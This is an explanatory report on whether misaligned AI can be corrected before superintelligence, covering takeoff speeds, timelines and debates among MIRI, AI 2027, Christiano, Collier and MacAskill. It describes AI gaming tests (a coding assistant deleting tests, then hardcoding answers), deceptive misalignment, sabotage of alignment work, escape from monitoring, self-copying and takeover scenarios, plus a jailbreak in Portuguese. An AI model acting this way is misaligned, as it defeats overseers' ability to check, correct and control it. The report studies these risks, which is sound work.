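# Is there time to correct AI systems before superintelligence?

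## What does it mean to say there is no time for correction?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Developers already do this work on the chatbots and coding agents they sell, mostly by trial and error. They train a system, find where it misbehaves, change the training and check again. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies are trying. Some authors who expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to kill everyone also think trial and error will not help, because the system will arrive and act too fast for anyone to find and fix the mistake.

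The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment for two decades, gives a short version of that claim in *The Problem*, its introduction to extinction risk. MIRI argues that developers will have to solve many problems on the first critical try (the first time an AI that could take over has a real opportunity to do so), with "little time to iterate". The phrase can refer to at least three different periods, and a person can believe that one is short and another is long.

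### Why one attempt may not be enough

Engineers who write ordinary software can usually find the line that causes a fault, but modern AI has no such line. Developers choose a learning algorithm and feed it data, and the algorithm adjusts a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, until the outputs score well. The resulting system can have the wrong goals for two reasons. The developers may have chosen the wrong target, which is a failure of outer alignment. Or the target may be fine, but training may still leave the system with some other goal that happened to produce good scores, which is a failure of inner alignment. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem and compares it with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and it produced people who like sugar because sweetness was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

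In a hypothetical case at a much smaller scale, a coding assistant deletes the tests that its code fails. An engineer notices and traces the habit to a training run that rewarded passing tests by any means. The engineer penalises deletion, retrains the assistant, and checks the new version on fresh tasks. The new version leaves the tests alone, but it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The original fault, aiming to pass tests instead of writing code that works, has persisted in another form, so the engineer has to start again.

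A round of correction consists of noticing a fault, finding its cause, changing the system and checking the change. Any of these steps can go wrong, so a repair may take several rounds. To do this work, developers can, for example, change the training data or the rewards, test a system by trying to provoke bad behaviour, or use interpretability, the attempt to read a network's internal workings directly.

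Some of this work aligns an AI through repeated dialogue with people or other AIs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's answers, and training moves the system toward answers they would rate highly. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. Other methods use written critique, or ask the system for its reasons and respond to them. These exchanges can reveal a problem and much of its cause. But changing the system beyond a single conversation normally requires more training, which has to fit into the same period as the rest of the correction work.

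The corrective window is the limited time in which people can notice a fault in an AI's goals and still repair it. MIRI argues that a capable enough AI would close this window itself. If an AI is pursuing a goal, a human plan to give it a different one is an obstacle to achieving the first. A superintelligence could presumably block such a plan, whereas a weak system can do little about it.

### Three intervals

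The time left for correction divides into three parts:

1. From now until AI automates AI research.
2. From automated AI research to superintelligence.
3. From superintelligence to the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Extinction, if it comes, may follow at once or years later.

People who talk about AI timelines usually mean the calendar time from now until some milestone, though not always the same one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a fairly precise set of milestones. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts with an Automated Coder, which could replace a project's whole coding staff. The next milestone also requires what the group calls research taste, which means setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. When AI matches the best human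 researcher at this too, the project has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe SAR as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. They now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, but other forecasters differ. SAR is a convenient marker for the end of the first interval.

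The takeoff is the progression from there to superintelligence. Along the way, AI reaches what the AI Futures Project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's model defines superintelligence as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect a quick takeoff. A machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could do the same. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes this loop in terms of the share of the work that AI does. An AI that does 1% of the work of building its successor speeds up progress only slightly, but one that does all of it, much faster than people and in millions of copies,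 would speed it up far more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better AI to work on research almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years.

Recursive self-improvement is a broader term than "intelligence explosion". It covers any process in which AI systems develop more capable successors that do the same in turn. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where humans still do almost all the work, and even where the gains soon fizzle out. Evidence that recursive self-improvement has begun is therefore not yet evidence of an explosion. The time available for correction depends partly on what Ord calls the generation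 time, which is how long one cycle of the process takes. If each AI helps to build the next, people need to find its faults before it does so. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that shorter cycles leave less time to verify each model. A misaligned system could also deliberately corrupt its successors, a danger that both Ord and Chan et al. raise, and people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to notice. The opportunity to correct AI systems could thus start to shrink during the takeoff, before any superintelligence exists.

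This report often uses two measures of speed. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. A pace multiplier is how many times faster capabilities are improving than in some earlier period, so it depends on the period chosen. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the baseline in Anthropic's safety policy is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. With a multiplier of two, capabilities improve as much during a three-month round of correction as they previously did in six months.

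The third interval is the hardest to determine because people might not notice the point of no return. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before AI governs anything. In one of his examples, AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or company will take the risk seriously. The third interval is then negative, because the point of no return comes before superintelligence. MIRI places the point of no return at the moment someone achieves superintelligence, which makes the interval zero. Others suppose that a superintelligence would need time to gain power in the physical world, and that people could still act during that time. Economic statistics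 may not show whether the point of no return has passed, since according to *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, it could fall years before or after world output starts to climb. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose their influence gradually over several years rather than on a single day.

### An invented chronology

The lengths of these intervals can vary independently. Suppose there are two worlds, both starting in December 2026, where each round of correction takes three months. The dates are made up.

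| | Long wait, fast takeoff | Short wait, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | January 2046 | January 2028 |
| Superintelligence | mid-February 2046 | January 2038 |
| Point of no return | mid-March 2046 | January 2041 |
| Full rounds before automated research | 76 | 4 |
| Full rounds after it | 0 | 52 |

In the long-wait world, someone could truthfully say in 2026 that superintelligence was almost twenty years off, yet people would not complete a single round of correction once AI had taken over the research. In the short-wait world, the alarming headline comes in just over a year, but thirteen years of work follow it. Some people do hold the short-wait view. *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that many of those who worry little about extinction expect human-level AI to arrive very soon but transform the world very slowly.

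Which world is safer depends on whether what developers learn from weaker systems carries over to a superintelligence, which the table does not show. The 76 early rounds are all on weaker systems. The long wait is very valuable if the lessons from those rounds carry over, but otherwise the rounds may leave the faults that matter uncorrected.

### Too few rounds, or a fault that nobody sees

Correction can fail because there is time for too few rounds of it, or because the fault does not show until it is too late to fix. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives both as well-known ways for trial and error to break down. In a fast takeoff, the first system to make the jump in capability has to be designed correctly on the first try. In deceptive misalignment, a system with the wrong goal behaves well in order to mislead its developers, so watching its behaviour does not reveal that goal.

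Only the shortage of rounds is about time. One of Kokotajlo's examples is a nearly pure case of it. A superhuman AI is still confined, nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers, who are not convinced of the risks, will soon build and release their own. Some people see the problem but do not have enough time to solve it or to convince the rivals. Leaded petrol, which the essay on iterative design uses as an analogy, had the opposite problem, because there was plenty of time but very little evidence of the harm. Engines ran more smoothly on it, no laboratory test of ordinary length would have exposed the harm, and the damage took decades to become clear.

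More rounds can make a fault harder to see. The same essay imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. The essay argues that RLHF has the same effect because it rewards whatever human raters fail to notice, though it grants that RLHF will probably fix some problems in the short term. The invented coding assistant's fault also became harder to see, since code that secretly recognises a test is harder to spot than a deleted test.

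Longer argument also doesn't help a judge who cannot follow it. In another of the essay's examples, a medieval lord has two AI advisers. One warns that an enemy's strange powder will explode, and the other says it has a harmless-sounding magical purpose. The lord knows no chemistry, so he won't learn which is right however long they debate.

The two failures interact. With extra years, researchers might build better tests that reveal a hidden fault. A fast takeoff can also hide faults that a slow one would expose because, as Ord notes, larger jumps between models remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of systems in between. Still, the two failures call for different remedies. Slowing down gives people more rounds of correction, but they can't correct a hidden fault until somebody finds a way to detect it.

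### The "no window" claim as premises

Authors who say there is no time for correction rarely spell out everything they rely on. A reconstruction needs roughly six premises.

1. AI will automate AI research within a few years, before anyone has a reliable way to set or check an AI's goals.
2. Superintelligence will follow automated AI research within months, or faster.
3. If that superintelligence has the wrong goals, the point of no return will come within weeks or months of its creation, if it has not already passed.
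4. Correcting weaker systems beforehand will not remove the faults that matter, because those faults first arise, or first show, in a system too powerful to correct.
5. A round of correction, by dialogue or by any other method, takes so long that too few will fit into the remaining time, even if AI does much of the work.
6. Developers and governments will not slow AI development enough to change this.

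The claim that there is no time for correction means that if the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, nobody will repair them before the point of no return. It takes separate arguments to show that the goals will be wrong and that wrong goals would lead to extinction.

A fast takeoff, a quick loss of control and slow rounds (premises 2, 3 and 5) together rule out correction after AI has automated the research. Premise 4, the only one that is not mainly about speed, determines whether the years before that are useful for correction. If it is true, the length of the wait matters much less than people tend to assume. It still matters a little, and MIRI wants superintelligence delayed for a long time, possibly for several generations of researchers, in the hope that they find methods nobody has now. If premise 4 is false, a long wait provides a long time for correction, so premise 1 matters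 a great deal.

Premise 5 also doesn't specify how many rounds are enough, which depends on the fault. One round might be enough to fix a badly chosen reward, while fifty might not be enough to fix a goal that nobody knows how to detect.

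## What do the authors who predict extinction say about timing?

Premises 1 to 3 each give a length for one of the three intervals, but few of the authors who make the claim have committed to all three. Most write much more about what a superintelligence would do than about when. Their main texts were published between 1965 and 2025, and only one, a fictional scenario, gives a date for every stage.

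### An explosion without a date

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, thought it "more probable than not" that people would build a machine far beyond any human intellect within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, and he didn't estimate how long the explosion would take. He also wasn't predicting extinction. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, although he added that it would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

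In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that an AI's intelligence might jump enormously once it passed some critical threshold. He compared this to nuclear physics. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine in 1933, and nine years later Enrico Fermi had a self-sustaining chain reaction running in Chicago. If AI resembles this case, a long period of slow progress is weak evidence that the jump is far away. Yudkowsky gave no date for the jump, but he imagined that an AI able to design proteins might need only about a week to develop molecular machinery.

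*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the physics of Fermi's reactor in more detail and shows how much a small difference in feedback can change the speed of a reaction. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows whenever k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, so Fermi could let the reaction run for 28 minutes and then shut it down. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the further decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, so adding roughly 0.006 to k would have made the reaction 1,200 times faster.

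In AI, the counterpart of k is the return on reinvested thinking, meaning how much further a system improves by using its latest improvement to work on itself. If the return is low, the process dies out. Suppose that improvement grows only with the base-ten logarithm of the work. An AI that does a million units of work on itself then gains 6 units of improvement. Adding those 6 units to the million and starting again gives about 6.000003, so the AI has practically stopped improving after one step.

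If returns are slightly above the break-even point, AI takes over research gradually, as part of a growing economy. Yudkowsky cites the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that world output would then double in somewhere between a month and a year. Output has never grown that fast, but people would have some chance to react. With much higher returns, they might have none. In that scenario, the first system to cross the threshold rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computers, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. Soon it designs proteins and orders them from laboratories, some of which advertise delivery within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular machines and then faster processors.

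Yudkowsky argues for this last outcome, also called a hard takeoff. One of his reasons is that evolution didn't need exponentially more effort for each large gain in our ancestors' brainpower. But he says people probably can't know the date of an intelligence explosion, and he notes that a hard takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals. So he also leaves the point of no return open.

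### Minutes, months or decades

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary now used for takeoff speeds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he sorted takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He chose these ranges because they differ in what people could still do. During a slow takeoff, governments could try policies and revise them. During a moderate one, they would have to improvise, without much time to analyse or test anything. A fast takeoff would leave no time for new decisions, so the outcome would depend on preparations already made.

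Bostrom thought a slow takeoff less likely than a moderate or fast one. He treated the rate at which a system improves as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once an AI does most of the work on itself, each improvement adds to the effort, so progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises at least as fast.

He also gave reasons to think that the difficulty might be low at the crucial stage. If the missing piece is software, plenty of powerful computers may already be available to run it. An AI that has just learned to read with real understanding could quickly absorb most of what humans have written. Some people who worry about AI disagreed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* replies to Bostrom's arguments for a hard takeoff and suggests that a soft one may be more likely.

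Bostrom didn't commit to a date for the arrival of superintelligence. He described how one might prepare in secret before it strikes, but he gave no figure for how long that would take.

### Confident about the outcome, vague about the year

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, but he didn't say in what year. To show how fast AI can progress, he cited AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. His illustration of how everyone might die is the most sudden in this literature. An AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, gets an unsuspecting person to mix the resulting proteins, and builds microscopic machines that multiply using sunlight and air. The machines spread through the atmosphere into people's bloodstreams, and then everyone dies within the same second.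 That second covers only the final strike, and Yudkowsky didn't say how long the earlier steps would take.

He did give figures for how quickly rival developers would catch up. He supposed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. In other examples the gap is six months. A careful developer therefore has limited time even if takeoff is slow, because keeping its own AI weak isn't enough to make the world safe.

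In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for a general audience, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, predict what will happen if someone builds superintelligence but decline to name the year someone will build it. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than the date.

The book also tells a story of how a takeover might go, as an example and not a forecast. A fictional company trains an AI, Sable, which secretly copies itself out of the company's computers and then acquires money and human helpers. Later it arranges the release of a virus that gives people cancer. Humanity gives AI more and more computing power in the search for treatments, and robots replace the workers who have died. Sable can't kill everyone on the day it escapes because it still needs human industry. It becomes far more intelligent only towards the end, and extinction follows. Unlike in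 Yudkowsky's earlier scenarios, people lose control before the AI becomes superintelligent.

MIRI says more about when AI will arrive. In 2025 it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and it would have been "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. That range covers nearly all of the twenty-year wait in the invented chronology. On takeoff, MIRI expects human-level AI to lead "quickly" to superintelligence but gives no number. Its evidence again includes Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to superhuman play in three days.

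Go is a favourable example, though, because a program can play against itself as fast as its chips allow, and every game ends with a clear result. AI researchers have to run experiments to learn whether an idea works, and large experiments take time.

MIRI warns that waste and heat from huge engineering projects could make Earth uninhabitable "within a few months". Those months start when an AI is already thinking at superhuman speed and building self-replicating machinery at an exponential rate, so the figure doesn't include the time it takes to reach that point.

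MIRI expects events to move quickly once a superintelligence exists. At a minimum, it pictures a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people. MIRI claims such an AI would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week (ten thousand weeks is about 192 years), though it grants that physical tests would slow the development of technology. MIRI also expects a hostile superintelligence to hide its abilities until it can strike decisively, so the AI could let people live for quite a while if killing them early would be risky.

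### A takeover with dates

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, took the opposite approach. They found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, so they wrote a month-by-month story that people could later check. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays a few months behind. These are the main dates in the worse of its two endings:

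| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI can do the work of the best human coder, faster and cheaply |
| August 2027 | AI can do the same for all AI research (the SAR milestone) |
| September 2027 | Monitoring shows signs that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest AI, is working against the company |
| November 2027 | AI is vastly better at AI research than the best human |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence, and probably the last month in which people could have kept control |
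| Mid-2030 | AI kills nearly everyone |

In the AI 2027 scenario, the takeoff lasts four months, from August to December 2027. AI is already speeding up research in early 2026, when it lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it could without AI. The speedup reaches 10-fold in June 2027 and about 50-fold in September, when the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. By then OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. The speedup is no larger because the company doesn't have enough computing power for the experiments.

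People in the story notice the fault while they still have some control. An older AI, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when testers add random noise to its network, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to sabotage the work. Other tests show that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. The safety team wants to shelve it, but DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 after quick changes to its written rules and a little retraining. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4's goals stay the same, and it designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4 instead of obeying OpenBrain.

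In one ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain tries to correct its AI but removes only the symptoms of the fault. More time would have helped only if people had used it to understand what was wrong. In the other ending, OpenBrain faces the same decision but slows down, and humans remain in control.

In the worse ending, people survive for about two and a half years after their last realistic chance to stop the AI. Agent-5 might be able to seize power openly in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it makes itself indispensable to the government instead. By mid-2028 it has completely subverted the system meant to monitor it. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to replace both AIs with a shared successor, which secretly serves the AIs' goals. Life gets better for a time, with cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. In mid-2030 the successor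 decides that people are in the way of its factories. It releases biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone. When it triggers them, most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the coding milestone alone was 2030. The authors also thought that the progress their story fits into 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. If the same factor applied to the four-month takeoff, it would last between 24 days and 20 months, which would leave time for between zero and six full three-month rounds of correction. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts, but *AI 2027* also made a weaker claim that didn't depend on a particular year, that superintelligence by the end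 of the decade is "strikingly plausible".

### Where the authors agree and where they differ

| Text | Arrival | Takeoff | Takeover to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Probably before the end of the twentieth century | An "explosion", with no duration | Predicts no extinction |
| *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, 2008 | No date | Possibly a sudden jump past a threshold | About a week from protein design to molecular machinery; no date for extinction |
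| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Probably unknowable | Argues for a hard takeoff | No figure |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No commitment | Moderate or fast more likely than slow, so anywhere from minutes to years | No figure |
| Yudkowsky's list, 2022 | No date | Perhaps too fast for people to react | Everyone dies within a second, after preparations of unstated length |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Declines to name a year | Late in the example story, after the AI has escaped | In stages, while the AI still needs human industry |
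| MIRI, 2025 | Perhaps within a year or two, probably within two decades | "Quickly" | Possibly a few months once self-replicating machinery is spreading |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Automated AI research in August 2027 | Four months | About two and a half years |

The authors who predict extinction agree that AI probably won't stay near human level for long, and that people won't regain control from a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Agreement among the eight texts in the table is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the texts are far from independent. Yudkowsky wrote three of them and co-wrote a fourth. He and Soares reviewed MIRI's essay, and Larsen did research at MIRI before he worked on *AI 2027*. The authors also draw on much of the same evidence, particularly from the game of Go.

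They agree much less about when superintelligence will arrive. Only *AI 2027* makes premise 1, that AI will automate AI research within a few years, a central forecast, and it presents this as the most likely outcome, not the median one. MIRI treats it as a serious possibility. The older arguments for extinction don't require it, so a reader could accept everything Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 and still expect superintelligence to be fifty years away.

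*AI 2027* describes a takeoff of about four months, which Bostrom would call moderate. If each round of correction takes three months, people could complete one round in that time. They could complete none in a one-day takeoff, which is fast in Bostrom's terms, and 160 in a slow takeoff of forty years. Premise 2 requires only that takeoff be as short as four months, so evidence against an overnight takeoff doesn't refute it.

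The figures for extinction run from one second to two and a half years, but they measure different things. One second is the length of a final attack. MIRI's few months cover the spread of machinery that is already replicating, and the two and a half years in *AI 2027* cover everything after people lose control. A longer gap before extinction doesn't necessarily give people longer to correct the AI. During the two and a half years in *AI 2027*, people rely on the AI for advice and on a monitoring system that it controls, and most of them think alignment has succeeded.

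## Does the case for extinction depend on a fast takeoff?

Several writers who predict extinction don't say how long they expect the takeoff to last. That would be a serious gap if their argument required a fast takeoff, but Yudkowsky says it doesn't. Some of his critics, including people who worry about AI themselves, think the argument works only if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable with little in between.

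### One try, at any speed

MIRI's claim about the first critical try rests on an argument with roughly four steps:

1. If an AI is too weak to take over the world, people can test it, survive its failures and repair it.
2. If an AI is able to take over and has the wrong goals, people can't repair it, because it will stop them.
3. The stronger AI differs from the weaker one in ways that affect whether alignment methods work.
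4. So methods that worked on weak AI may fail on the first AI that could take over, and people won't get to learn from that failure.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. One difference is that the stronger AI has an opportunity that the weaker one lacked. MIRI's Rob Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, imagines a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup, because the general gets only one new soldier a day. If a coup takes 1,000 soldiers, a loyal general and a patient traitor behave the same way on day 999. On day 1,000, the general has almost the same army but can now stage a coup, and the ruler's earlier tests are little evidence of whether he will.

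The AI itself may also have changed. A weak AI has no use for plans to take over, so the first dangerous AI might also be the first to put much effort into scheming. Its safety training might also not cover the new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares give a small example in their 2025 book. In 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese.

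None of the four steps is about speed. Even if AI took a century to get from chatbots to superintelligence, there would still be a first system able to take over. Speed matters because it affects how different that system is from the ones people have already studied. Suppose a round of correction takes three months. At the old pace of progress, the newest AI is three months ahead of the last one that people finished checking. With a pace multiplier of 12, it is ahead by what used to be three years of progress, so something important is more likely to have changed.

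### Jumps and speed

People use "fast takeoff" to mean either progress that takes little calendar time or progress that comes in large jumps. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

| | Slow in calendar time | Fast in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| **Small steps** | Decades of slightly better systems, with time to study each | *AI 2027*, where each system is a bit better than the last but is soon replaced |
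| **Large steps** | Years of little progress, then a new method that leaps ahead | An AI that rewrites itself into a superintelligence overnight |

Smaller steps in capability make the last safe system more like the first dangerous one, and more time between the two lets people learn more from the safe one. A long wait followed by a large jump could be nearly as bad as an overnight intelligence explosion, because people would have spent the wait studying a system too different from the dangerous one.

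The danger from AI can rise suddenly even if its abilities improve gradually. For example, a general whose army grows by one soldier a day can suddenly gain the power to overthrow the ruler, once the army is large enough to win.

### Does the 2025 book need a jump?

In *More Was Possible*, her Asterisk review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier says the book's argument depends on a fast takeoff but the book doesn't defend the idea. She counts two sentences about it in the introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier thinks this assumes that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for people to learn anything about it from them. She argues that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is also fairly fast. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the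 intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the abbreviation is the book's title). He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers could draw on everything they had learned from earlier spacecraft, but they would still have only one attempt. Harms argues that the attempt is irreversible because failure kills everyone, however familiar the technology is. Failures with weaker AI are practice at a related, probably easier task. He grants that this practice is valuable and wants regulation to slow AI down so that people get more of it. He understands Yudkowsky to mean that current alignment work is relevant but insufficient.

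Collier and Harms narrowed their dispute considerably in the comments on Harms's post. Collier withdrew her claim that the book depends on an intelligence explosion, but she still thought it needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors. Her main complaint was the book's certainty. She would have agreed that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but the book says that everyone will die. Harms accepted that the book doesn't prove this.

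They didn't settle whether the book's story contains a jump. Its AI, Sable, thinks for sixteen hours overnight, develops a way of thinking that the company's monitoring can't follow, and works out how to escape. Collier saw this as a sudden new ability. Another commenter thought Sable improved on earlier models about as much as recent real models improved on their predecessors. Bensinger says the overnight run was taken from the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model that had recently attempted the ARC-AGI puzzles.

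If Sable is only a stronger version of models that already cheat on coding tasks, the story doesn't require an unusually large jump in capability. But the story can't show that monitoring would fail at such a step, because that failure is part of the plot. Collier also had a good reply, that what people learned from the earlier models should help them contain Sable.

### A blurred boundary

The book's online supplement says that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, much as a spacecraft on Earth is in different conditions from one near Mars. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) finds no clear reason to expect such a sharp break. Collier similarly doubts that there is a particular level of intelligence at which an AI can take over. An AI might also need slow biological experiments,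 and its chances would depend on how people and other AIs responded. She expects a wide range of AIs that outperform human experts but can't take over alone.

If Collier is right, an AI's ability to take over is a matter of probability. Suppose that three successive AIs have the wrong goals, and that their chances of a successful takeover are 5%, 10% and 20%. If all three try, people have about a 68% chance of surviving, and would then have three real attempts to learn from. There would be more than one chance to correct AI systems, as Collier says, but each takeover attempt would put everyone's life at risk.

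Suppose the AIs can estimate their chances of taking over. One with a 5% chance might prefer to wait, since a failed attempt would probably get it shut down. People would then see no attempts until some AI had a 90% chance. But an AI that expected its developers to retrain or replace it next month might try anyway. So gradual progress produces the most informative failures only if some AIs act too early, through impatience, bad judgement or fear of being replaced.

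Other critics doubt that a single system will take over. They expect successive waves of AI to gain more control while people correct course along the way. In that scenario there is no dramatic first try, but people could still gradually lose influence, as Kokotajlo describes.

### The rocket that blew up

An earlier dispute was about how hard it is to get something right the first time. In April 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket blew up on a test flight. Yudkowsky argued that aligning a superintelligence was like having to land Starship safely on its first flight. If people can't do that with a rocket, he thought, they aren't ready for the harder problem of alignment.

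Many readers objected that SpaceX hadn't needed the launch to succeed. Nobody was on board, and losing a rocket was a cheaper way to learn than preparing until the company was sure. Because SpaceX had chosen to take that risk, the explosion was only weak evidence of what it could have done with more preparation.

One critic accepted the comparison and asked how much a reliable first flight would have added to the budget. The critic considered a 10% increase manageable and a doubling a problem, but nowhere near a reason to expect doom. At ten times the budget, society would face a hard political problem. The critic also thought Yudkowsky had confused having no chance to retry with having no chance to experiment, since engineers with only one launch can still test the engines, fly smaller rockets and run simulations. Another reader replied that even good engineers almost never get a new and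 complicated design right on the first attempt.

The rocket analogy doesn't show how hard alignment is, but it usefully separates retrying from experimenting. Developers can't retry if the first critical try fails, but they can experiment on weaker systems beforehand. The dispute over step 3 is about how much they can learn from those experiments. Experiments on rockets are informative partly because a rocket can't behave well in order to pass a test, whereas an AI might do so if it is deceptively misaligned.

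### Why progress might be gradual, and still quick

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, made an influential case for gradual progress in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any past growth of the world economy.

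His main argument was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI would already be very valuable, so companies would have good reason to build and use it. He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

Human evolution is a counterexample. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees, but only humans built civilisations. Kraus suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may have a threshold like this in mind. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, so that ability could improve abruptly when selection happened to favour it. AI developers pursue useful abilities all the time, so they should find the easy improvements earlier.

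If Christiano is right, people will be able to study AIs only a little weaker than the first dangerous one. AI will also have already changed the world a great deal, and governments may take the danger more seriously. This makes step 3 less worrying, but the general still has a new option on day 1,000.

Christiano wasn't certain either. Bensinger points out that Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he later lost the bet.

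A slow takeoff could also be over quite soon. If world output began a four-year doubling in January 2030, it could begin a one-year doubling in January 2034 and the takeoff would still count as slow. That leaves time for 16 three-month rounds of correction. If each doubling then took half as long as the one before, the entire series would fit into eight years. A slow takeoff also doesn't have to start later than a fast one. It requires weaker AI to transform the economy first, so its effects could appear sooner. And the 16 rounds aren't guaranteed, because the point of no return could come before the economy speeds up at all.

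The blogger Zvi similarly argues in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI has spent longer between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein than Yudkowsky expected. But he thinks the whole transition will probably take years, not decades. He believes that what people now call slow progress is still fast enough to leave them effectively one chance to get it right, although with many warnings beforehand. Those years also give him a lot of hope, because people can achieve a lot even in months if they use the time well.

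### Can each AI help to align the next?

In his review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill complained that it skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He suggests using that period to align AI systems in steps. People would first align or control an AI slightly below human level, then work with it to align the next one, then work with both to align the one after that, and so on. This would add a great deal of labour to alignment research, and people would get a much better idea of what the first superintelligences will be like.

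In his comment on Bensinger's reply, MacAskill guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at current rates will happen in one year. He gives a much larger intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance. He still puts the risk of AI takeover at only about 1–10%, so his relative optimism must rest on something other than slow progress.

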